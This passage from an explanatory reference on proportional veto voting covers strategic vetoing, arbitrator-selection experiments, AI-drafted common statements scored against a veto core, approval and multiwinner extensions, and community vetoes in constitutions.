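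The figure of 2*ℓ* − 1 is therefore reasonable for disputes that resemble a choice of location, such as where to build a library or how much to spend on roads. It is a poor guide when an outcome is a minor convenience for most people and a disaster for a few.

Cai and colleagues note that without the distance assumption, distortion has no limit in general. Even if researchers scale every voter's values to the same total, distortion still grows with the number of options. Kizilkaya and Kempe suggest studying minority protection under scaled values too, and they think that expressing this protection in terms of distances may require a subtler measure or entirely new ideas.

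## What happens when voters use their vetoes strategically?

The guarantees described so far assume that voters strike or rank options honestly. But a voter who expects somebody else to strike their worst option can use their own strike on another one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara choose among four options by Mueller's voting by veto and strike in that order:

- Ann ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*.
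- Ben ranks them *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*.
- Cara ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*.

If all three are honest, Ann strikes *d*, Ben strikes *c* and Cara strikes *a*, so *b* wins. Ann can do better by striking *b* and leaving *d* for Cara to strike. Ben still strikes *c*, and Cara, choosing between *a* and *d*, strikes *d*, so Ann's favourite, *a*, wins.

This is risky if Ann is wrong about Cara. If Cara's ranking is really *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, she strikes *a* instead, and Ann ends up with *d*, her last choice. Voting by veto guarantees that a voter avoids their last choice only if they are willing to strike it.

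### When every voter is strategic

Between 1978 and 1982, Hervé Moulin and the game theorist Bezalel Peleg studied what happens when all the voters think this way. According to Ianovski and Kondratev, who summarise the results, honest striking may not be a voter's best plan, but three theories of strategic behaviour still lead to the outcomes of honest striking:

- *Maxmin play*: each voter chooses the plan whose worst possible result is least bad. For Ann this means striking *d*, since *d* might win if she strikes anything else.
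- *Strong equilibrium*: no coalition can gain by changing its members' plans together. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara have committed themselves to striking *d*, *c* and *a*. Anyone who wants *a* to win needs Cara to change her strike, and Cara prefers *b*.
- *Dominance solution*: voters rule out any plan that never does better than another and sometimes does worse, then rule out more plans on the assumption that everyone else has done the same.

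Ann's trick works because Cara can respond to what Ann does. If voters strike in a fixed order and can all foresee one another's strikes, the result is what honest voters would reach in the reverse order. Cara goes last, so she can always strike *d* if nobody else has, and the others can treat it as gone. Ben can likewise make sure *c* is struck. That leaves Ann to decide between *a* and *b*, and she chooses *a*. Honest voters striking in the order Cara, Ben, Ann would also choose *a*.

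Every order of honest strikes leads to an option in the proportional veto core, so the group still ends up with an option in the core when all its members are strategic. But strategic voting changes who benefits from the order. In the earlier example with two voters and three options, striking second is better if both voters are honest, but striking first is better if both are strategic. If only one of them is strategic, that voter can gain at the other's expense.

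### Striking all at once

The order of vetoes doesn't matter if everyone vetoes at the same time. Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, analyse a procedure in which the voters together have one veto fewer than there are options. If two voters veto the same option, more than one option is left, and one of them is chosen at random.

A voter's best reply is to strike the worst of the options that the others have left alone. So in equilibrium, no two voters strike the same option, exactly one option remains, and there is no other option that everyone prefers to it. Kirneva and Núñez prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that honest voters could reach by striking one at a time in some order. They also prove that no coalition can gain from a deal that all its members would have reason to keep.

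The theory does not determine which equilibrium the voters will reach. In one variant of an example from the paper, three voters rank four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*; *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*; and *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*. Everyone wants *d* struck, but if only one voter strikes it and the others strike their second-worst options, that voter gets their third choice and one of the others gets their favourite. If all three strike *d*, a random draw picks *a*, *b* or *c*. If all three strike their second-worst options, *d* wins.

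To avoid this, voters must know one another's rankings and guess correctly who will give way. Kirneva and Núñez think the first assumption is reasonable for small committees. The second is harder to defend, and the laboratory experiments described below suggest that people often guess wrong.

### Misreporting a ranking to change the core

Voters who submit full rankings can play the same trick. The core often contains several options, so Ianovski and Kondratev consider a *pessimist*, who judges a set of winners by its worst member. For example, suppose that three voters rank three options:

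- Ann ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*.
- Ben ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*.
- Cara ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*.

Everyone prefers *a* to *c*, so *c* is not in the core. Only Cara ranks *b* last, and one voter out of three cannot block an option, so the core is *a* and *b*. Ann ranks *c* last, which has no effect because *c* would lose anyway. If she instead reports *a*, *c*, *b*, then she and Cara both rank *b* last and can block it. Everyone still ranks *a* above *c*, so the core becomes *a* alone.

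Ianovski and Kondratev prove that a pessimist can find such a lie, or learn that none exists, in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work does not explode as the numbers of voters and options grow. The method is:

1. Find the worst option in the core by the voter's true ranking. Call everything the voter prefers to it good and the rest bad.
2. Put the good options at the top of the ballot.
3. Look for a bad option that some coalition would block if the voter ranked it next. Put it there, and repeat.
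4. If the ballot is complete, it is a successful lie. If no remaining bad option fits, no lie works.

In the example, *a* is good, and *b* and *c* are bad. Ann cannot rank *b* second, because it would survive there, but she can rank *c* second and then *b* third. The method never needs to backtrack, because ranking more options above a bad one can only make it easier to block.

So a voter who knows everyone else's ranking can easily do the calculation. Other rules are vulnerable too. A theorem by Duggan and Schwartz implies that, with three or more options and no dictator among the voters, any rule that could elect each option on its own can be manipulated by pessimists or by *optimists*, who judge a set by its best member. In 2020 Ianovski and Kondratev left open whether an optimist can ever manipulate the core.

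Voters cannot take away another group's protection by lying, because a coalition's power to block an option depends only on its own members' ballots. In the 60/40 example, 60 people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The 40 block *a*, and the 60 cannot save it whatever they report. If the 60 exaggerate by ranking *b* last, they block *b*, and the winner is *c*, which they like least.

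### Who draws up the list

Changing the list of options is often easier than lying about a ranking. In the 60/40 example, *b* wins only because *c* is available, although everyone prefers *b* to *c*. The next table shows how adding options changes the core. Option *a′* is a slightly worse copy of *a*.

| Options on the list | Ranking of the 60 | Ranking of the 40 | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *b*, *a* | *a* |
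| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *c*, *a* | *b* |
| *a*, *b*, and a *c* that everyone ranks last | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* and *b* |
| *a*, *a′*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *a′*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *c*, *a*, *a′* | *a* |

With two options, the 60 can block *b*, because 60% of the voters and 50% of the options add up to 110%. Adding *c* lowers the share of options the 60 prefer to *b* from a half to a third and raises the share the 40 prefer to *a* from a half to two thirds. The majority can reverse this by adding a copy of its own favourite. The minority could then add two more options like *c*, making *b* the only option in the core again, and the two sides could continue this indefinitely.

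Padding the list with extra options also lets smaller groups exclude their last choice. Five people out of 100 can do this once the list has 21 options, so anyone who can add options freely can give small groups a veto.

One safeguard is to limit how many options each person can propose. Mueller's procedure allows one per voter and adds the status quo. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer all 60 of their own proposals to everything else, while the other 40 like those proposals least and agree on which are worst. The list has 101 options. The 60 can block all the minority's proposals and the status quo, and the 40 can block the 40 majority proposals they like least. The winner is then one of the 20 majority proposals that the minority minds least, which gives members of the majority a reason to propose something moderate.

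Another safeguard is to let a neutral body draw up the list, as arbitration agencies do. Neutrality matters because an employer and a union with opposite rankings end up with the middle-ranked of seven names. An employer who wrote the list could therefore include five arbitrators who favour employers and be sure of getting one of them.

Groups could also delete any option that everyone ranks below some other option. But a single voter could keep *c* on the list by claiming to prefer it to *b*. Deleting *c* would also leave the 40 people with no protection, since the decision would become a majority vote between *a* and *b*.

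Some rules resist some kinds of padding. Veto by consumption ignores an option that everyone ranks last, so in the table's third row it elects *a*, just as it would without *c*. Under PluralityVeto, adding options that nobody ranks first cannot help a minority, but only a majority can be sure of excluding its last choice. A minority's power to block *a* depends on how many options it prefers to *a*, and nobody can tell from rankings alone whether those options were added in good faith.

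### Choosing arbitrators in the laboratory

Arbitration agencies often use a procedure called *veto-rank*. Both sides receive the same list with an odd number of names. Each side simultaneously strikes just under half of the names (two out of five, for example) and ranks the rest. Of the names neither side struck, the one with the best combined rank wins.

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) point out in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* that having each side strike two of five names and rank the rest works well only if both sides are honest. Suppose one side ranks the names *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and the other ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*. If both honestly strike *d* and *e*, then *a* and *b* tie. The first side can make *a* win by striking *b* instead of *d*. But if each side strikes the other's favourite, they end up with *c* or something worse.

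They proposed *shortlisting* as an alternative. One side picks three of the five names, and the other side chooses one of those three. The first side's best strategy is to list its favourite of the other side's top three with the other side's two least-liked names. The chosen name is then always in both sides' top three, and no other name is better for both.

De Clippel and colleagues compared the two procedures in an experiment with 158 New York University students, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. Each student played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. In each round, a pair chose one of five options, which paid each student $1.00, $0.75, $0.50, $0.25 or nothing, depending on that student's assigned ranking. Both students knew both rankings. In the table, a result is bad if another option paid both students more or if it was one of either student's two lowest-paying options.

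| Ranking of the second student (the first always had *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*) | Honest choices under veto-rank | Bad results under veto-rank | Bad results under shortlisting | Bad results if students chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*, *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* | 50% | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 43% | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*, *e* | 31% | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| *e*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | 26% | 21% | 10% | 60% |

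Shortlisting did better in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the third. Most dishonest choices under veto-rank were not random mistakes. Depending on the rankings, between 28% and 69% of them were a best reply to an honest partner. As students gained experience, results improved with directly opposed rankings, but bad results under veto-rank became slightly more common with the other three pairs, probably because knowing the rules does not help people guess who will give way.

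The third row shows a weakness of shortlisting. Both students ranked *b* second, so it was an obvious compromise. A selfish first student would offer *a*, *d* and *e*, expecting their partner to pick *a*. Some partners chose *d* or *e* instead, which cost both students money. This rarely happened in the second row, where no such compromise existed, so the partners seem to have been punishing greed. Many students may have expected this punishment, since 42% of those who went first put *b* on the shortlist.

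Some evidence from real disputes also points to strategic behaviour. De Clippel and colleagues examined cases from New Jersey, which used veto-rank from 1985 to 1996 to choose arbitrators for disputes with public employees. They found 249 instances where an employer judged the same two arbitrators in two different cases and neither arbitrator had been chosen in between. In about a third of these, the employer reversed their order. Employers may have changed their minds for other reasons, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment.

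De Clippel and colleagues also proved that a simultaneous procedure for two sides cannot always lead to an efficient result in both sides' top half if it never uses a random draw or if it leads to a single predictable result for each pair of rankings. The theorem about simultaneous vetoes is consistent with this because Kirneva and Núñez use a random draw to punish voters who strike the same option, and they allow several equilibria.

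### Gradual vetoes and fairer shortlists

Letting people strike one option at a time can help them coordinate. Under *gradual veto*, both players strike an option simultaneously, see what is left and strike again. If they strike the last two options at the same time, a random draw decides between them. *An Experiment on Two-Person Social Choice* (Baş, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that compared gradual veto with shortlisting and with a procedure in which both players struck two of five options at once. Gradual veto did well on both total payoffs and equality, while striking two at once did poorly on both.

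The clearest results in that earlier experiment came from pairs with identical rankings, who should have found it easy to choose their shared favourite. They did so 96% of the time under gradual veto and 91% under shortlisting, but only 71% of the time when they had to strike two options at once. Honest vetoes cause the problem here. If both players strike the same two options, three are left, and a random draw may not pick the best. A pair can be sure of the best option only if the players strike all four of the others between them.

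Baş then ran a new experiment with 290 students at Sabancı University in Turkey. It used the same four pairs of rankings as the New York experiment, payoffs from 0 to 400 units, and new random partners in each round. Besides gradual veto and shortlisting, it tested two procedures that the economists Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho had proposed to make shortlisting fairer:

- Under *alternate shortlisting*, the first player offers at least three options. The second player either chooses one of them or rejects the list and offers a new one with one more option, from which the first player chooses.
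- Under the *compromise rule*, the first player sets the length of the shortlist at three, four or five. The second player then decides who draws it up and who chooses from it.

| | Gradual veto | Shortlisting | Alternate shortlisting | Compromise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest choices | 60% | 55% | 52% | 45% |
| Results that no other option beats for both players | 76% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
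| Results in both players' top three | 76% | 83% | 80% | 75% |
| Average payoff | 239 | 257 | 266 | 246 |
| Average gap between the two payoffs | 77 | 97 | 104 | 96 |
| Second player punished a greedy shortlist | – | 21% | 15% | 0% |

Gradual veto produced the most honest choices and the most equal payoffs, but also the lowest average payoff. Its advantage was clearest when there was an obvious compromise. With the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*, *e*, pairs chose *b* in about 70% of rounds, compared with about 43% under shortlisting. It did worst with the rankings *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *e*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, where both players would have preferred another option to the one chosen in 44% of rounds, compared with 17% under shortlisting. It also did poorly when the players agreed about everything except which of *a* and *b* was best. They ended up with *c* or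 worse in 40% of those rounds, presumably because each had struck the other's favourite.

In the earlier experiment, gradual veto was no less efficient than shortlisting. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the experiments differed in ways that may matter. Players in the earlier one kept the same partner for five rounds, which gave them time to learn who would give way, and most were not students. Baş's participants met a new partner each time, which is closer to a situation where people vote together only once.

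Both of Barberà and Coelho's procedures reduced the advantage of going first. Under ordinary shortlisting, the first player earned 18 units more than the second on average. The gap was about 5 units under alternate shortlisting, and under the compromise rule the first player earned 15 units less. Baş notes that, at least in theory, both procedures are robust to someone strategically adding candidates to the list.

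In all these experiments, two people played for small sums with complete information about each other's preferences. Real disputants have more at stake and usually know less. Their ignorance may make strategic voting less of a problem, because it is hard to leave an option for the other side to strike without knowing what they dislike. De Clippel and colleagues cite a result by Bloom and Cavanagh that if each side thinks every possible ranking by the other is equally likely, honest voting is an equilibrium under veto-rank and leads to efficient results. Strangers in a one-off dispute may come close to meeting that condition, unlike unions and employers who have dealt with each other for years.

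## Can veto protection work with open-ended options, several winners or none?

The proportional veto core requires a list of options that can be counted. A group writing a joint statement has no such list, because it could choose any text. Other groups have a list but may pick several options from it, or none.

### Finding a common statement

The Habermas machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. Tessler and colleagues presented it in the journal *Science* in 2024. They tested it in a citizens' assembly and found that people who used it moved towards a common position. It works as follows:

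1. The members of the group write down their opinions on a question.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from these opinions. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze voting rule picks a winner.
3. The machine repeats the drafting until it has four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement.

The Schulze rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise compares chains of majority victories. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think it is the wrong rule for finding common ground because even a slight majority can override everyone else. In the 60/40 example it elects *a*, the last choice of 40 people. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but this doesn't guarantee any particular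 group influence.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule because it is *clone-proof*, meaning that adding copies of an option doesn't affect whether that option or a rival wins. Chooi and colleagues regard this as a drawback in this setting. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements, which everyone finds interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51 of 100 voters slightly prefer the insulting statement, the Schulze rule elects it. Under the proportional veto core, two offended voters can block it, because they are 2% of the voters and prefer 99% of the statements to it.

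Copies of an option can distort the core when people with a stake in the outcome write the list. Here a model generates the statements, so the number of copies is useful information about how often it produces that kind of statement.

### Vetoing a share of the probability

Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the list with a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model with a fixed prompt. They use probabilities instead of counting options. A coalition blocks a statement if the coalition's share of the voters, plus the chance of drawing a statement that all its members prefer to that one, is more than 100% + ε. The statements that no coalition blocks make up the *ε-proportional veto core*. With ε = 0 and a finite list of equally likely options, this is Moulin's core.

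The tolerance ε is necessary because the exact core can be empty when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and everyone prefers larger numbers. All the voters together can block every number, because there is always some chance of drawing a larger one. With ε = 1%, they can block only the numbers up to 6. The chance of drawing a number above 7 is 1/128, or about 0.8%, which is too small to block 7 or anything larger.

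A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest ε at which it survives. It measures how far the statement is from being common ground, and zero is ideal.

The distribution determines how much each coalition can block, so whoever chooses it has a lot of power. Chooi and colleagues say it must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a neutral language model, or statements written from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters.

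They also consider a distribution that reflects strength of feeling. Each voter has the same total value to divide among the options, and an option's probability is the average value it receives. The table applies this method to the two sets of scores at the start of this reference, with plausible scores for *c* where the example gave none.

| Scores of the 60 for *a*, *b*, *c* | Scores of the 40 for *a*, *b*, *c* | Probability of *a*, *b*, *c* | Core |
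|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 32%, 65%, 4% | *b* |
| 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 66%, 20%, 13% | *a* |

In the first row, the 40 people block *a*, because 40% + 68% is more than 100%. In the second row, their total is only 74%, and the 60 block *b*. The rankings are the same in both rows, but the 40 now get their way only when they have more at stake. But this gives voters a reason to exaggerate their scores.

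### Sampling and striking

At any tolerance ε, a random statement is in the core with a probability of at least ε. With ε = 5%, 60 random statements therefore include at least one from the core with a probability of at least 95%. The Habermas machine's batches have 16 statements each, for which the guaranteed probability is only 56%.

Recognising which statement is in the core is harder. Chooi and colleagues use a version of Mueller's voting by veto:

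1. Draw a large number of random statements.
2. Draw a random voter, who strikes the worst statement still on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

The survivor is in the core of the sample because voting by veto always ends in the core. It is probably also in the ε-core of the whole population. If it were not, some coalition in the population could block it by more than ε. In a large enough sample, that coalition and the statements it prefers would both appear in close to their proportions in the population, so the coalition could block the survivor there too. The proof involves only one coalition for each sampled statement, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of voters.

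The required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². To be 95% sure of getting a statement in the core, the formula gives about 10,800 statements at ε = 10% and about 47,900 at ε = 5%, regardless of the number of voters.

No method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Suppose there are only two possible statements, half the voters prefer each, and the model writes one of them 52% of the time. With ε = 1%, only the more frequent statement is in the core, because its supporters' 50% of the vote plus its 52% frequency makes 102%, above the 101% needed to block the other. Identifying it with 95% confidence is like working out which way a slightly biased coin leans, and takes about 1,700 draws.

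These numbers are far too large for human voters, who can't pick the worst of 10,800 statements at once. They could compare two statements at a time, but the whole procedure would then need about 58 million comparisons. The guarantee is therefore practical only if models predict the voters' choices or much smaller samples usually work.

### How well small samples work

Chooi and colleagues tested small samples on six American political topics, using fictional voters. For each topic they repeated the following steps ten times:

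1. They drew 100 people from a set of invented personas modelled on the US census.
2. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement on behalf of each person and then ranked all 100 statements as each person would.
3. Each voting rule saw only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, in four separate draws.

They then calculated the critical ε of each rule's choice for all 100 voters and statements. The table gives the averages.

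| Rule | Abortion | Average of the other five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Borda | 0.75% | 0.16% |
| Schulze | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| Instant-runoff | 2.03% | 1.13% |
| Plurality | 8.65% | 2.31% |
| A random statement | 6.09% | 0.95% |

Veto by consumption was bound to do well on a measure derived from the core, but it is useful to know that 20 voters and 20 statements were enough. Plurality clearly failed, doing worse than a random choice on every topic. The evidence against the Schulze rule is much weaker. With 100 voters, 1.08% is about one voter, so on average its choices came close to the core even on abortion. The five rules came in the same order on real rankings from a public library of election data, which matters because one model had generated both the statements and the votes in the main experiment.

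The researchers also asked a language model to write the common statement. On abortion, the model's statement had an average critical ε of 1.03% when it was given only the topic and 0.30% when it was also given descriptions of the 20 voters. When all the voters were conservatives, these figures rose to 27.8% and 10.7%, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.13%. A random statement scored 17.5%, so the model did worse than chance when given only the topic. It seems to write statements that suit the general public rather than any particular group, which is a good reason to let the people concerned vote.

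### Letting several options pass, or none

When a society only decides which options are acceptable, any number of them may pass, as when a review board decides which treatments doctors may offer. In Dong and colleagues' model, voters rank the options and also say which ones they accept.

Moulin's core can give absurd results here because it ignores acceptance. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* has an example with three voters:

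- Voter 1 accepts *b* and *c*, and ranks the options *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*.
- Voter 2 accepts *b* and *d*, and ranks them *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*.
- Voter 3 accepts *c* and *d*, and ranks them *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*.

Each voter vetoes their last choice, so only *a* survives. Nobody accepts *a*, while two of the three voters accept each of the others.

Dong and colleagues first propose the *disapproval veto core*, which adds to Moulin's the condition that a coalition can block an option only if none of its members accepts it. In the second set of scores above, if the 60 people accept only *a* and the 40 accept all three options, *a* passes because nobody rejects it, and *c* fails because the 60 reject it and prefer both other options. *b* also passes, even though 60 of the 100 people reject it, because they prefer only one option to it, and 60% + 33.3% is less than 100%.

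The *approval-weighted veto core* removes this flaw by comparing a coalition's size with the number of voters who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. The 60 opponents of *b* are 150% of its 40 supporters, so they can block it even if they prefer no other option to it, and only *a* passes. An option that nobody accepts fails automatically. In the three-voter example, all four options fail.

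A coalition of *s* of the *n* voters is weakest when all the others accept the option, so its guaranteed veto power is *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. For 100 voters, the table compares this with the proportional share, *s*/*n*, and with doubling everyone's share.

| Members | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Double shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
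| 33 | 33% | 49% | 66% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Both stronger versions exclude anything that fewer than half the voters accept. The approval-weighted version does so without giving small groups much more than their proportional share. Moulin's limit on veto power doesn't apply here, because the society can reject every option.

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on their 319 ethical questions, for which people ranked four AI-written answers and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core passed an answer that fewer than half accepted. In the 50 cases mentioned earlier, a simple majority threshold passed an answer that a minority could have blocked. The approval-weighted version can make neither mistake, and it passed roughly as many answers as the majority threshold did, so the extra protection excluded few answers. Dong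 and colleagues counted every unmarked answer as accepted, which may overstate acceptance.

The disapproval veto core did even worse on other data. In all nine political surveys and all 60 kidney allocation cases, it included at least one option that most voters rejected.

Under proportional shares, an option can also pass *because* more people object to it. Suppose that 34 of 100 voters reject *x* and rank it last of three options, while the other 66 accept it. The 34 are just enough to block it, since 34% + 66.7% is more than 100%. Then three more voters join who also reject *x* but rank it second. The original 34 are now only 33% of the 103 voters, which is too few to block *x*, and the newcomers can't help because they prefer only one of the other options to *x*. Under the approval-weighted version, the newcomers make no difference because 66 people still accept *x*.

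Dong and colleagues also discuss excluding an option when another is decisively better. In 175 of the 319 questions, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone, and they argue that only such answers should pass in those cases. This is more debatable, because one mild objection would exclude an answer that everyone else accepts.

### Ballots that only record acceptance

Approval ballots ask voters which options they accept, without asking for a ranking. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* gives more protection to *flexible* voters, who accept a large share of the options. Its guarantee is called *flexible-voter representation*. If enough voters are flexible enough, the winner must be acceptable to at least one of them, even if they don't all accept the same options.

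Under the best possible guarantee, a group can keep out an option that all its members reject if each member accepts at least a share *s* of the options and the group makes up more than 1 − *s* of the voters. For example, if each member accepts at least nine options out of ten, the group needs more than 10% of the voters. No rule can guarantee more, because if all voters accept a share *s* and spread their choices evenly, any winner is unacceptable to 1 − *s* of them.

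Ordinary approval voting, in which the option with the most acceptances wins, protects only groups larger than 1/(1 + *s*), or 52.6% in this example. The optimal rule is a version of the points test for the proportional veto core:

1. With *m* options, each voter has *m* points and divides them equally among the options they reject.
2. The option with the fewest points wins.

With ten options, a voter who rejects only one gives it all ten points, while a voter who rejects nine gives each of them about 1.1. If there are *n* voters and *m* options, the voters hand out at most *nm* points, so the winner, which has the fewest, gets at most *n*. A voter who accepts at least a share *s* of the options gives each rejected option at least 1/(1 − *s*) points, so at most (1 − *s*)*n* such voters can have rejected the winner.

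Giving flexible voters extra weight makes sense if accepting many options is a sign of willingness to compromise. It makes less sense when one party runs 20 candidates and another runs two, because the first party's supporters would look more flexible just because they have more candidates to accept.

### Choosing several options together

When a group chooses several options, it usually tries to give every large faction some of its favourites. This works for a buffet, where people can ignore the dishes they dislike, but less well when everyone has to live with all the chosen options. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) gives the example of a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Members may care more about avoiding too many rules they oppose than about including their favourites.

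The *proportional multiwinner veto core* gives each coalition a share of *m* − *k* + 1 vetoes in proportion to its size, where *m* is the number of options and *k* the number of winners. Suppose 100 people choose ten of 20 draft guidelines, which gives 11 vetoes. A coalition of 40 has a share of 4.4 vetoes, so it can use four. If all its members rank the same four drafts last, the full group can't adopt any of them. If they agree on the worst eight, the full group can adopt at most four of those. Under majority rule, the other 60 people could impose all eight.

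The group can find such a committee by choosing one option with any rule that always picks from the ordinary core, removing it from the list and repeating. Aziz and colleagues prove that this always works, but also that checking whether an arbitrary committee qualifies is *coNP-complete*, which means that probably no method is fast in every case. An outsider could therefore find it hard to audit a committee that the group chose in some other way.

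The same repetition produces a full ranking, which is useful if nobody knows yet how many options the group will adopt. Micha and Kizilkaya show why a group should not take a shortcut, using an example with five voters:

- Voter 1 ranks the options *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*.
- Voter 2 ranks them *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*.
- Voters 3, 4 and 5 rank them *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*.

Running veto by consumption once and ranking the options from the last to fill up to the first gives *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*, which is exactly the majority's ranking. Neither *b* nor *d* is too high on its own, but together they take the top two places, even though 40% of the voters prefer both *a* and *c* to either of them. Running the rule again after removing each winner instead gives *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, so the minority has a say in the second place.

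Under Micha and Kizilkaya's guarantee, a group that almost agrees loses at most one place per disruptive option. The guarantee also works for vetoes. In the guidelines example, suppose that the 40 people still oppose the same four drafts, but half of them rank one other draft below some of the four. The 20 who still agree perfectly could keep out only two of the four on their own. All 40 together lose one veto because of the disputed draft, however many of them disagree about it, so they can still keep out three. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss in every case.

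## What happens when whole communities hold a veto in government?

A *community veto* is a constitutional right of a named group, such as a language or religious community, to stop decisions. When a community vetoes a law, the old law usually stays in force, whereas a voter who strikes an arbitrator from a list leaves the group with other names to choose from.

Suppose the 60 Reds and 40 Blues who disagree about everything adopt a rule that a law needs a majority of each colour. Twenty Blues can then stop any law, since the other 20 are not a majority of the 40. Twenty people who share some other grievance have no such power, because they are not a group named in the constitution. The Blues would keep their veto even if only five of them were left, whereas veto power under the proportional veto core depends on a group's size.

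A community veto can also be used any number of times. Under the proportional veto core, 40 people out of 100 can exclude three options out of ten. With a community veto, the same 40 can reject every proposal the Reds make until the Reds stop making them. As with a qualified majority, whoever is content with the status quo then gets their way.

### The arguments of Calhoun and Lijphart

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina who was also vice-president of the United States, gave the classic defence of such vetoes in an essay published in 1851, a year after he died. His argument, reprinted in the modern collection *Union and Liberty*, starts from taxation. Some people pay the government more than they get back, and others get back more than they pay. The two sides form parties, and whichever has the majority can live at the other's expense. Elections don't prevent this, because they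 only make rulers answer to that majority. According to Rice's *John C. Calhoun* (1991), he thought a written constitution, a division of powers and a free press were useful but insufficient.

Calhoun's remedy was the *concurrent majority*. The government would consult each major interest separately, and each could stop a law through its own majority. Calhoun answered the objection that nothing would ever pass by arguing that necessity would force people to compromise, as it does in a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict.

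Calhoun most wanted to protect the interests of Southern slaveholders. Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population, but his scheme gave them neither a vote nor a veto.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the modern case in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). Lijphart had studied countries such as the Netherlands, where deeply divided communities governed together peacefully, and identified four features of what he called *consociational* democracy:

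- a government that includes the leaders of all the main communities
- proportional shares of seats, public jobs and money
- self-government for each community in its own affairs
- a mutual veto

Lijphart argued that the veto is necessary because a minority with seats in the government can still lose every vote there. He admitted that a minority could use a veto to tyrannise everyone else but gave three reasons to expect restraint. Every community has a veto, so a community that overuses its own invites retaliation. Having a veto makes people feel secure, so they seldom need to use it. Leaders can also see that constant vetoes would paralyse the country they share.

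### The critics' case

All three reasons depend on leaders wanting the common government to work. A party that would prefer a different state, or no state, may welcome paralysis. Others can use a veto as a bargaining chip, which Brian Barry called "offensive" use and Viktor Orbán practised in the EU.

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth is the extreme example. Under the *liberum veto*, any one member of its parliament could end the session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. Foreign powers bribed deputies to object. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but within four years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country. Calhoun cited the Commonwealth in support of his own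 argument, since it had lasted about two centuries under unanimity and had been a great power for part of that time. But its veto belonged to individuals, so it is a poor guide to vetoes that need a majority of a large community.

Critics also argue that giving vetoes to named communities entrenches the divisions the vetoes are supposed to manage. If the constitution gives power to Reds and Blues, a politician gains little by appealing to both, and voters who identify as neither are less well represented. Donald Horowitz, a leading critic of Lijphart, argued that leaders who owe their position to one community have little reason to be moderate. He preferred electoral rules that make them seek votes from other communities.

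Lijphart later preferred to let groups define themselves, for example by winning seats under proportional representation, rather than have a constitution list them in advance. This addresses the objection about identity better than the one about deadlock.

### How much can pass

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis offered a way to predict deadlock. A *veto player* is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The prediction depends on the set of policies that every veto player likes at least as much as the status quo.

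Suppose schools teach two hours a week in a minority's language. The minority's party wants eight hours, Party X wants four, and both have a veto. Each party prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. X will accept anything from two hours to six, because six is as far from four as two is. The minority's party will accept all of these, so any figure between two and six can pass.

- If party Y, which wants three hours, gets a veto too, the range shrinks to between two and four.
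- If party Z, which wants one hour, gets one as well, no increase can pass.
- If instead a party that wants six hours had joined X and the minority's party, nothing would have changed, because it would accept everything they both accept.

So the distance between veto players matters more than their number. The status quo matters too. If the schools already taught five hours, X would want fewer and the minority's party would want more, so no change could pass.

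A veto is also weaker if two parties must use it together. If Y and Z can stop a proposal only by acting together, anything up to four hours passes, because Y doesn't object. Northern Ireland's 2022 reform uses this idea.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

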